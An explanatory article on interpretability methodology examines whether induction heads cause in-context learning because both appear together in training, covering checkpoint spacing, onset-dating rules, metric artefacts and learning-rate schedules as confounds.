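# Confounds in inferring that a circuit causes a capability because both appear at the same time in training

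## Stating the claim: what shared timing is supposed to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations take place inside a neural network. Most of this work examines finished models, but some researchers follow a model through training, and they sometimes see a circuit form at the same time as a capability appears. A circuit is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A capability is something the model can do, which researchers measure by its performance on a task or its loss on a class of tokens. The natural inference from the shared timing is that the circuit produces the capability. That may well be right, but the timing could also have another explanation, called a confound.

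The standard case is the argument that induction heads cause in-context learning in language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made this argument in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), where they also listed the main reasons to doubt it.

### The circuit

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anyone who has the checkpoints can later run a test on each one and plot the score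 against training time. The onset of a circuit or a capability is the point where its curve starts to rise sharply, as defined by a stated rule.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores each earlier position using the contents of that position and the current one, turns the scores into weights, and brings over information from each position in proportion to its weight. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time.

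The induction circuit joins two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, such as "Mrs" and "Dursley", then other material, then A again.

- In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came just before.
- In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with this stored information at every earlier position. The match is at "Dursley", so the head attends there.
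- The head copies what it finds into the output, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data. It also needs two layers in an ordinary transformer, because an attention score depends only on what the two positions contain. The position of "Dursley" contains nothing about the token before it until an earlier head writes that information there.

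Researchers use the name "induction head" in two senses, as the forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out. One is the two-head mechanism just described, which Anthropic's researchers worked out in very small models. The other is behavioural, and Olsson and colleagues apply it to models of all sizes. They feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that induction would pick out and raises that token's probability. The prefix-matching score is the share of the head's attention that goes to that token. A head that passes this test can also do other things on ordinary text. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that also followed a sentence across its English, French and German versions. So when someone reports that induction heads formed in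 a large model, they mean that heads passing a behavioural test appeared, and those heads may or may not use the two-head mechanism.

### The capability

In-context learning means using earlier text in the prompt to predict better, without any change to the weights. People measure it in two ways. The few-shot measure is accuracy on a new case after the prompt has given several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations. The other measure is how far the loss falls along an ordinary text as the model has more of it to draw on. Olsson and colleagues chose the falling loss because it does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks, though they acknowledged that it isolates no specific behaviour. Their in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 500th token of a text with the average loss at the 50th. This gives a single number per checkpoint,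 which makes the timing comparison possible.

Few-shot accuracy and the falling-loss measure can depend on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a representation of the task shown in the examples. In the larger models, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more on the falling-loss measure. The claim that a circuit "causes in-context learning" is therefore not definitely true or false unless it specifies the measure.

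### What Olsson and colleagues observed

They analysed 34 models, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer network with 13 billion parameters, with one training run per model. In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. In their technical notes, they place the change earlier for the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Before the rise, the ratio was under 1.2.

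Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump there, the only interruption in its steady flattening. When the researchers tracked the losses on 10,000 individual tokens and reduced them to two dimensions, each model's path turned sharply at the same point. They call this window a phase change, meaning a short period in which a model's behaviour or internal structure changes abruptly. The ordinary one-layer model, which cannot build the two-head circuit, had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

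The model's errors fit the claim, as the timing does. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, became easier to predict over the window. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". We would expect that mistake from a model that had begun to copy, but not particularly from one that had simply become better at using long texts. I would call this better evidence than the curves, except that it bears only on copying, and the claim is about in-context learning in general.

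In their case for a causal reading, Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads form abruptly at the same time as in-context learning rises sharply, in a wide variety of models, large and small. They argue that this is very unlikely to happen so often by chance, so the two are almost surely connected, and that the simplest connection is that induction heads are the main mechanism behind the rise. They add that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during this window, so one might "naively" attribute that share to induction heads.

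They caution that the large models have only about 15 checkpoints each, saved at training steps that double each time. For most of these models, one checkpoint is at 2.15 billion tokens and the next is at about 4.3 billion, so only one falls inside the window. Two curves that both jump between the same neighbouring checkpoints could therefore have onsets a billion tokens apart. The small models have a checkpoint roughly every 50 million tokens, so their onsets can be timed much more precisely.

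Their next worry is a shared latent variable. The phase change may be when the network learns to compose layers, so that later heads can use the output of earlier ones. That would make induction heads possible, along with many other mechanisms, some of which might also improve in-context learning. The one-layer model can't separate these explanations because its heads can't compose at all, which rules out the other mechanisms as well as induction heads. The worry is greater for larger models, which have more heads available for other composed mechanisms.

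The flat score after the window raises a different problem, because the components that produce it could still be changing. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling as training goes on. A model that goes from 3.5 nats at token 50 to 3.1 at token 500 has the same score as one that goes from 2.5 to 2.1, but the 0.4-nat drop later in training is probably harder to achieve and may need additional mechanisms.

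### Four versions of the claim

People often run together several claims that need different evidence:

- Induction heads contribute something to in-context learning.
- Induction heads produce most of the in-context learning present just after onset.
- Induction heads produce most of it at the end of training.
- Induction heads had to form first, in that without them the capability would have developed later or never.

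Induction heads almost certainly contribute something on the falling-loss measure, because ordinary text repeats itself and a head that copies repeated sequences must help there. The claims about "most" also require evidence of how much these heads contribute, and that evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models, where they had no ablations (tests that remove a component and record what the model loses). They also considered the claim about onset more solid than the claim about the end of training. In the large models, the window closes after perhaps 1–2% of training, so other mechanisms could take over during the rest.

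The claim that induction heads had to form before few-shot learning could develop can be true even if the finished model doesn't rely on them. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and later change. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. If so, the model would need induction heads to learn few-shot learning but not to perform it afterwards. The reverse can also happen. A finished model may rely mostly on one circuit for a capability, even though another circuit would have provided that capability just as early if the first had never formed.

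### Rival causal diagrams

An arrow below means "brings about". Each of these four structures could produce a circuit score and a capability score that rise together:

- circuit → capability
- circuit ← common cause → capability
- cause X → circuit, and separately cause Y → capability
- one change in the model → both the circuit score and the capability score

In his classic treatment of common causes, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, so that p(A and B) > p(A)p(B), then either one causes the other or a third factor causes both (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020). One of his examples is a theatre troupe whose two leads eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others.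 Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%, although neither infects the other. The common cause "screens off" the correlation, meaning that once we know whether the food was bad, knowing whether one actor is ill doesn't help us predict whether the other is. The analogous test in a network would compare runs in which layers began to compose at the same time, and check whether the onset of induction heads still predicts the onset of in-context learning. The hard part is measuring composition separately from induction.

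Two changes with separate causes can coincide because so much changes in one direction during training. Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*, observed that any two quantities that both rise over time will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Two hundred checkpoints from one run are not two hundred independent observations, because they all come from the same training history. Olsson and colleagues have stronger evidence than a shared trend, because they found a shared abrupt change in many runs. But runs that share a recipe can repeat the same coincidence. If X depends on the amount of data and Y on the learning rate, and every run uses the same settings, any coincidence in their timing will recur in every run. In this study, models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order. More runs with the same settings would not expose the coincidence,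 but runs with different settings might.

The last diagram applies when the two scores are not distinct enough for one to cause the other. Typing "Lew" does not cause someone to type "Lewis", because it is part of the same act. Prefix matching is measured from attention and the in-context learning score from loss, so they are different quantities, but they overlap. By definition, an induction head promotes the token that followed the current one earlier in the text, and the loss late in a text falls partly because the same pairs of tokens recur. To the extent that the in-context learning score measures copying, it is unsurprising that it rises when copying heads appear.

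### What an intervention adds

All of these diagrams fit the same curves, so we can't tell which is right by observation alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, in interpretability, a correlation between A and B is consistent both with A causing B and with a confounder causing both, and that interventional evidence can distinguish the two. The philosopher Woodward (2007) defines causation in terms of intervention. Roughly, X causes Y if X and Y would remain correlated under some ideal manipulation of X, with nothing else manipulated. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. In the usual notation, p(storm | low reading) is high, but p(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than p(storm), where "do"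 means that an experimenter has set the value.

Suppose an experimenter keeps the circuit from forming and otherwise trains the model as before. If the circuit causes the capability, the capability score should stay low or rise late. If the two have a common cause or separate causes, the score should rise at the usual time. To tell those two cases apart, the experimenter has to change the timing of the suspected common cause and check whether both onsets shift with it. Double measurement is harder to rule out, because blocking the circuit lowers both scores, as it would if the circuit were a real cause of a wider capability. The experimenter then needs a capability measure that leaves out tokens the model could get by copying.

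The intervention also has to match the version of the claim being tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. It does not show that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. To show that, researchers have to interfere with formation itself. Olsson and colleagues did this with an architectural change that made induction heads easier to form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) did it by excluding from the training loss the tokens that induction could predict, 31.7% of the total.

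Neither kind of change is a clean test. A change to the architecture or the loss can directly affect other components, and then a lower capability score does not show that the circuit causes the capability. If the score rises at the usual time without the circuit, a different circuit may have replaced it, so the original could still be what produces the capability in an ordinary run.

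## Measuring when the circuit and the capability appear

A researcher should check that a circuit and a capability appeared at the same time before asking why. Both onset times are estimates that depend on the rule used to date them and on how often checkpoints were saved. Choosing a different score can also shift either estimate.

### Rules for dating an onset

The simplest rule takes the first checkpoint at which a score exceeds a fixed threshold. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used it to compare changes inside models with how well those models predict human reading times. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for the steepest acceleration instead. For a score f and a chosen stretch of training Δ, their onset is the time t that maximises

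[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the gain over the next stretch minus the gain over the last one. A third rule comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They fit three joined straight lines to the curve, for the early stagnation, the abrupt rise and the plateau, and take the first knot (the point where the first two lines meet) as the onset.

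The choice among these rules can change which of two curves counts as rising first. In a hypothetical example, with each score expressed as a percentage of its final value, the circuit score rises by 5 points per checkpoint from the start of training, while the capability score stays at zero until 2.5 billion tokens.

| Tokens (billions) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
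| Circuit score | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

With a threshold of 20%, the circuit's onset is at 2.5 billion tokens and the capability's is at 3.0 billion, so the circuit came first. Steepest acceleration, taking Δ as one checkpoint, reverses the order, with the circuit's onset at 3.0 billion (a gain of 35 after a gain of 5) and the capability's at 2.5 billion (25 after 0). The piecewise-linear fit agrees with the acceleration rule because the curves bend at those points. The order differs only because the rules define "starts to rise" differently.

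Each rule has a weakness. Aoyama and Wilcox preferred a threshold to acceleration because small fluctuations throw acceleration off more easily. But a threshold has to be higher than the score chance would produce, and for prefix matching that score depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens gives each of them 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score had to reach 0.72 to beat chance at the 1% level with a four-token context, but only 0.16 with sixteen tokens. Replotting training time on a logarithmic scale can move the bend that the acceleration and knot rules rely on, while a threshold crossing stays at the same checkpoint. When Chen and colleagues replotted their curves against the overall size of the model's weights, the abrupt changes remained.

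Olsson and colleagues defined their window using only the rate of change of the in-context learning score, then showed that prefix-matching scores rose inside it. This is a reasonable way to show that the two changes overlap, but it doesn't date each change separately.

### Checkpoint spacing in the large models

For the large models, no rule for dating the circuit and the capability could have recovered their order, because only one checkpoint, near 4.3 billion tokens, falls inside the window. In the two largest models, that checkpoint came later, perhaps after the window, because the number of tokens per step rose after the previous checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens.

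To show whether the circuit or the capability appeared first, we need at least one checkpoint in the run where one score has risen and the other has not. Drawing a line between neighbouring checkpoints doesn't help, because the shape of the curve between them is unknown.

The circuit and capability scores could have jumped in the same interval by chance. Fifteen checkpoints leave 14 intervals. If we assume, for simplicity, that each onset is equally likely to fall in any interval, independently of the other, the chance that they share one is 14 × (1/14)², or 1 in 14 (about 7%). If a researcher would also have counted neighbouring intervals as a match, the chance rises to 40 in 196, about 1 in 5.

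The toy assumption that each onset is equally likely to fall in any of the 14 intervals favors the causal claim, because it makes a chance match look less likely than it is. Neither onset is likely in the first few dozen steps, when the network has learned almost nothing, and if only four intervals were realistic candidates, the chance of a match would be 1 in 4. But the onsets matched in all six large models. If the runs were independent, the chance of that would be (1/14)^6, or about 1 in 7.5 million, but they shared a recipe and data, so they weren't independent. These calculations also don't rule out a common cause, which would put both onsets in the same interval however closely spaced the checkpoints were.

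In the small models, about 40 checkpoints fall within the phase change, so a gap of 100 or 200 million tokens between the onset of the circuit and the onset of the capability should be visible.

Later work has often had the same limitation. In the public Pythia models, Aoyama and Wilcox found that the in-context learning score rose most between the neighbouring checkpoints at 1 and 2 billion tokens, just as induction heads emerged. In their own two-layer model, the score diverged from that of a one-layer model between 32 and 64 million tokens, also a single doubling, and the induction heads formed in the same interval.

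### Scores that create or hide a jump

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, the choice of score can affect whether the circuit seems to appear before the capability. Aoyama and colleagues tracked several scores on repeated random tokens in a 125-million-parameter model. The best head's prefix-matching score and the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts only the cases where the correct token is the model's top choice, so a token can climb from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second place without raising accuracy. Someone who compared prefix matching with accuracy would find that the circuit came first, and might mistake a lag caused by the scoring method for a delay between cause and effect.

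Longer answers increase the lag. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.5, independently, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this rises to 59%. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy would therefore look like a late, sudden jump in the task score. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous metrics to check for this kind of artefact, and still found the abrupt changes.

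Averaging has the opposite effect and hides jumps. If a new skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on 1% of tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.02 nats. When many such skills arrive at different times, the average loss can fall smoothly. To look for these jumps, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tracked the loss on each token separately and divided each change in it among different directions in which the weights had moved. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed in the same way along the same direction.

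The researchers tested this on a three-layer model learning to add three-digit numbers, where some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most about 51% of any group. When they used the split losses, carries made up 97% of the purest group. About 36% of the split-loss groups had a jump after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, compared with none of the ordinary-loss groups. The researchers found similar jumps for grammatical constructions in a small model trained on Wikipedia.

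These jumps occur in the share of the loss assigned to one direction of weight movement, and a token's total loss can still fall smoothly. Even so, a flat average is poor evidence that nothing else changed while the circuit formed. The method also needs frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the arithmetic model every 20 steps and note that this may be infeasible for larger models.

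### When the two scores overlap

Prefix matching and accuracy on repeated random tokens are an extreme case of overlapping measures, because both are measured on the same sequences and a model can do well only by copying. Their rising together is a useful check on the measurements but provides little evidence about any wider capability.

The in-context learning score comes from ordinary text, so the overlap is smaller, but it could still be large. If a quarter of the tokens at position 500 complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text, and the model's advantage on those tokens grows by 1.6 nats while nothing else changes, the score rises by 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 nats. That equals all the in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues observed after the window. In the Harry Potter passage, most of the changes were on repeated text, and experiments that suppress copying during training suggest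 that the score mainly tracks copying.

To measure the overlap, a researcher can split the evaluation tokens into those that copying could predict and those it couldn't, then plot performance on each group separately. If only the first group improves when induction heads form, the timing supports a claim about copying. If the second group improves at the same time, that improvement needs an explanation beyond copying.

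### Public models with early checkpoints

Many public models can't be used for this work because their first useful checkpoint comes too late. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the original OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the first comes after 4 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and Wilcox left out BLOOM, another open model, for the same reason.

The most closely spaced early checkpoints are from GPT-2 models that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) released with over 600 checkpoints per run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) added a set called Parc, which covers only the first 4,000 training steps.

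| Models | Runs | Early checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2, 117 and 345 million parameters | 5 seeds per size | every 50 steps (about 26 million tokens) from step 100 to 2,000 |
| Parc, 130 to 169 million parameters | 6 seeds for each of 3 architectures | 73 within the first 2.1 billion tokens |
| Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 10 seeds up to 410 million parameters, 1 above that | doubling up to 1 billion tokens, then about every 2 billion |

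Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the onset of induction heads from batch size and context length. It would put the onset near step 800 in the Stanford models, well within the period when Stanford CRFM saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. Pythia has the widest range of model sizes, but its checkpoints give only a rough estimate of when induction heads form.

Two of the three architectures in Parc, Mamba and RWKV, have no transformer-style attention heads, so they can't contain the usual induction circuit. All three saw the same text at the same steps. If in-context learning rose on the same schedule in all of them, attention heads would be a less convincing explanation of its timing. Michaelov and colleagues found that the probabilities the three architectures assigned to words correlated at 0.93 or higher at every analysed step from step 80 onward. But they tested single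 words within single sentences, where there is little repetition for induction heads to use.

When a model's checkpoints are too sparse, its developer can rerun the start of training and save more often. The research institute Ai2 did this for its OLMo 2 1B model, using the same initial weights, and released the checkpoints as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Training is not perfectly repeatable, and Ai2 warns that the rerun may differ slightly from the original. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare when a circuit appears in one run with when a capability appears in the other.

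### A minimum standard

A claim that a circuit and a capability appear at the same time should rest on at least ten or so checkpoints within the window where they emerge, spaced much more closely than the gap the researcher hopes to detect. Researchers should measure the capability with both a continuous score and an all-or-nothing one, and use more than one rule to date the onset on each curve. If the order of the onsets changes between reasonable measurement choices, researchers should report that the onsets are too close to separate.

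Each onset estimate also needs an error range. In *Position*, a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) stress that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed. Aoyama and colleagues worried that onset estimates from single runs could be noisy, so they repeated six training configurations with three seeds each and got narrow 95% intervals. Within one run, a researcher can resample the evaluation texts and re-estimate the onset each time.

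The most informative quantity is the gap between the two onsets in the same run. Suppose the circuit appears at 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 billion tokens in three runs, and the capability appears at 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 billion. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, but the circuit appears 0.1 billion tokens earlier in every run. Reporting separate averages would hide that consistency.

### What a clear order would establish

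If the capability clearly rises before the circuit, then the circuit did not cause the initial rise, though it may have contributed later. This inference holds only if the circuit measurement can detect a half-formed circuit. In the invented curves above, the circuit score was already at 25% of its final value when the capability began to rise.

If the circuit appears first, it still may not cause the capability, because a common cause could produce the circuit quickly and the capability slowly. A circuit can also cause a capability without appearing before it. For example, a head that copies tokens changes the model's predictions as soon as it works, so if copying is the capability, the two should rise together. A real delay is more likely if the circuit makes something else easier to learn or needs another component before it is useful.

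Chen and colleagues found a delay of this kind in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In all three seeds, the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved sharply only after that. Aoyama and Wilcox saw the same order in Pythia. The order was less clear in their GPT-2 models, where grammar scores rose, paused at around 32 to 64 million tokens as the attention pattern emerged, and then rose again. The pattern may have enabled the second rise, but it can't explain the first because it emerged later.

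Across seeds, models with more of the attention pattern were not reliably better at grammar, which gave Chen and colleagues a reason to doubt that the pattern mattered at all. They therefore tested its effect directly instead of relying on the order in which the pattern and the improvement in grammar appeared. When they trained models with a penalty on the pattern, the sharp improvement in grammar did not appear.

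## Ruling out the training schedule: warmup, learning-rate decay and batch size

Once closely spaced checkpoints confirm that a circuit and a capability rose together, the next confound to check is the training schedule, the settings that developers choose in advance and may vary during training. The main one is the learning rate, which scales how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually raise it from near zero to a peak (warmup) and later lower it (decay). Because the learning rate affects the whole network, it can cause two otherwise unrelated changes to happen at the same time.

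### How warmup can time two changes at once

Suppose a change inside the network needs a certain cumulative learning rate, meaning the sum of the learning rate over all tokens so far. If the peak rate is 1, each token at the peak adds 1 to this sum. During a linear warmup over W tokens, the rate after n tokens is n/W and the sum is n²/(2W). At the end of warmup the sum is W/2, half of what it would have been at the peak rate throughout. After that, while the rate stays at its peak, the sum is n − W/2.

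If the learning rate rises linearly from zero over the first 1.5 billion tokens, the warmup counts as 0.75 billion tokens at the full rate. A change that needs 1 billion full-rate tokens therefore needs another 0.25 billion after warmup, and appears at 1.75 billion tokens instead of 1 billion. Any other change with the same requirement is delayed by the same amount, whether or not the two are connected.

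| Cumulative learning rate needed (billions) | Arrival at constant peak rate (billion tokens) | Arrival with warmup (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.75 |

Warmup also brings early changes closer together in relative terms. At a constant learning rate, the changes that need 0.1 and 0.4 billion would occur a factor of four apart, but during warmup they occur a factor of two apart. If a developer saves checkpoints at doubling intervals, the changes are then one interval apart instead of two, which makes them easier to mistake for a single event.

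Real networks won't follow this rule exactly, because progress depends on the size and direction of the gradients as well as on the learning rate. Some changes may also happen only once the learning rate reaches a certain level, however long training has run. But the rule gives a definite prediction to compare with experiments.

### The check by Olsson and colleagues

Olsson and colleagues report in their main text that the phase change doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step). Warmup in the small models ended at 1.5 billion tokens, before the window they give there for the phase change, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But their technical notes put the phase change in those models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, so warmup ended inside the window. They mention the overlap in the notes but do not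 rule warmup out. The small models are also the ones with closely spaced checkpoints and ablations, so the problem affects the paper's best evidence.

By contrast, when Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay at step 4,750 (about 5 billion tokens), every model's loss curve deviated slightly at exactly that step. We would expect a direct effect of the schedule to look like this, and the deviation shows that the curves were sensitive enough to pick up a small effect.

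The phase change, by contrast, didn't occur in the ordinary one-layer model, although that model went through the same warmup. Two-layer models whose architecture was changed to make induction heads easier to form went through the phase change earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained in the same way. So warmup alone can't cause the phase change or determine when it happens.

Warmup could still have helped determine when the phase change happened. The learning rate stops rising when warmup ends but doesn't jump, so there may be no visible mark at that step, and a shortfall in cumulative learning rate can delay a change that happens well afterwards. In the example above, the change came 0.25 billion tokens after warmup ended. Looking only for a scheduled event at the same moment as the phase change would miss this kind of influence.

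The Pythia models provide evidence against the narrower idea that the end of warmup triggers the phase change. Their warmup lasts 1,430 steps, or about 3 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the in-context learning score rose most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, when the learning rate was about 35–70% of its peak. In-context learning can therefore develop before warmup ends, but this result doesn't show how much earlier the score would have risen at the full learning rate.

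### Experiments that changed the warmup

Training the same model with a different warmup directly tests whether the warmup explains the timing. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Read Out*, a study of the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the network's last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. One run halved the warmup from 1,430 steps to 715. Two others kept the original warmup but multiplied the readout's learning rate by 0.25 or 4.

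To track the readout matrix, they described each token's row as a combination of a few learned directions, called features, and measured each feature's strength at 16 checkpoints. In the baseline run, the median feature peaked at step 64, and feature strengths changed fastest at step 1,024. Halving the warmup changed neither step.

The checkpoints were too far apart to show whether warmup affects the timing. Under the cumulative-learning-rate rule, halving the warmup should bring an early change forward by a factor of √2, from step 64 to about step 45. The nearest checkpoints were at steps 32 and 64, so they could easily have missed this shift. Similarly, the rule predicts that a change at step 1,024 would move to about step 724, but there was no checkpoint between 512 and 1,024.

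If a change happens when the cumulative learning rate reaches a fixed value, quadrupling the rate during a linear warmup should halve the number of steps the change needs. The runs with different readout learning rates fit this rule rather well. He and colleagues found median peaks at steps 128, 64 and 32 for multipliers of 0.25, 1 and 4. The checkpoints are so coarse that other rules would fit too, but the result gives no reason to dismiss cumulative learning rate as a measure of training progress.

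The evidence is also limited because He and colleagues trained each model once and measured the readout, not induction heads. The shorter warmup also changed how the readout developed, even though the two dates stayed the same. The share of features that peaked early and then faded rose from 22% to 44%, although these shares are sensitive to how the researchers defined the categories.

Their experiment also matters for capability scores, because the readout affects when information in a model's hidden states appears in its outputs. In the run with the slowest readout, the model's outputs took until step 2,048 to reflect the information about the next token that a simple classifier could read from its hidden states. In the other runs, they reflected it by step 1,024. The in-context learning score depends on the readout, but prefix matching doesn't, because it is computed from attention weights.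 A slow readout could therefore delay the capability score without delaying the circuit score, and a faster one could make the two coincide.

A second experiment shows more clearly that warmup can bring two changes together. Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026), in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, studied a language model that learns to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text, instead of predicting one token after another. It had 170 million parameters, and they trained it on 354 million tokens of web text. They tracked two abilities, using gaps such as "the ___ of":

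- The support test checks whether the model ranks words that occur in that gap in real text above equally common words that don't.
- The frequency tests check whether it ranks the words that do occur by how often they occur. One version looks only at the top choice, and the other compares words in pairs.

They dated each ability to the first checkpoint where its score had reached 90% of its largest gain. Then they repeated the training with an added warmup of 384 steps, about 157 million tokens. If the warmup was linear and the timing of each ability depended only on cumulative learning rate, each date should have moved later by half the warmup's length, about 79 million tokens.

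| Ability | Original schedule, mean of 3 seeds (million tokens) | Predicted with warmup | Observed with warmup, 1 seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 116.3 | 195 | 186.8 |
| Frequency, top choice | 234.3 | 313 | 191.7 |
| Frequency, pairs | 247.4 | 326 | 255.6 |

Support moved almost as far as predicted. The pairwise score hardly moved, and the top-choice score came earlier than in any of the three original runs, so the gap between support and top choice shrank from 118 million tokens to about 5 million, or 12 training steps. Someone who saw only the run with warmup would have concluded that the model learned both abilities at once.

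With a single seed, we can't be sure how much of this would replicate. The dating rule may also have contributed. It uses the largest gain within the training window, so if warmup left a score still climbing when training ended, its 90% mark would be too low and the model would reach it too soon. That could explain why the top-choice date moved the wrong way. Even so, Müller and colleagues show that a gap that is obvious under one schedule can nearly disappear under another.

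### Why scores jump when the learning rate falls

Lowering the learning rate can make the loss fall quickly on many kinds of token without any new circuit. At a high rate, each update tends to overshoot in the directions where the loss is most sensitive, so the weights bounce back and forth and the loss stays higher than it needs to be. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle. Under Pythia's cosine schedule, the rate starts to fall as soon as warmup ends, but very slowly at first. In the models that He and colleagues trained on this schedule, it was still within 0.2% of its peak after 10 billion tokens, well after induction heads usually form. In runs as long as Pythia's, decay is therefore a greater concern for capabilities that appear late in training. In short runs it can matter earlier. Aoyama and colleagues also used a cosine schedule, but over only 1 billion tokens, so the decay overlapped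 with the formation of induction heads.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula that separates this effect from ordinary learning. The loss after s steps is

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂,

where L₀, A, C and α are positive constants fitted to training runs.

- L₀ is the loss that remains however long training continues.
- S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at every step so far. The term A·S₁^(−α) shrinks as S₁ grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. This is the cumulative learning rate again, now applied to the loss as a whole.
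- S₂ measures how far and how recently the learning rate has fallen. The term C·S₂ is the additional drop in loss that comes from decay.

If the learning rate falls by δ at one step, S₂ grows by δ at that step, by λδ at the next, by λ²δ at the one after, and so on, where λ is slightly below 1. The total approaches δ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.999, that is 1,000δ, and half of it accumulates within about 700 steps. The drop in loss therefore starts when decay starts but takes many steps to complete, so a score can jump some way into the decay and look like a separate event.

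All-or-nothing scores exaggerate the effect of learning-rate decay, as they do any improvement in per-token accuracy. The in-context learning score is less sensitive to decay because it is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. If decay lowers both losses by the same amount, the score doesn't change.

To test whether learning-rate decay explains the shared timing, a researcher can copy one checkpoint and continue training along two branches, one with decay and one at a constant learning rate. Developers often change the data mixture when decay begins, so both branches need the same data. If the circuit and capability scores jump only on the branch with decay, decay explains why they jumped together. A stronger test starts the decay at several different points and checks whether the jump follows each time. In LLM-jp-4, a family of models from a Japanese research consortium,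 scores jumped after decay began on each branch. A jump that follows the start of decay is weak evidence that a new circuit formed, unless the circuit was absent just before the decay.

### Batch size and context length

Batch size is the number of sequences the model processes before each update, and context length is the number of tokens in each sequence. Their product is the number of tokens per update, which is used to convert training steps into tokens. Batch size and context length also affect when induction heads form.

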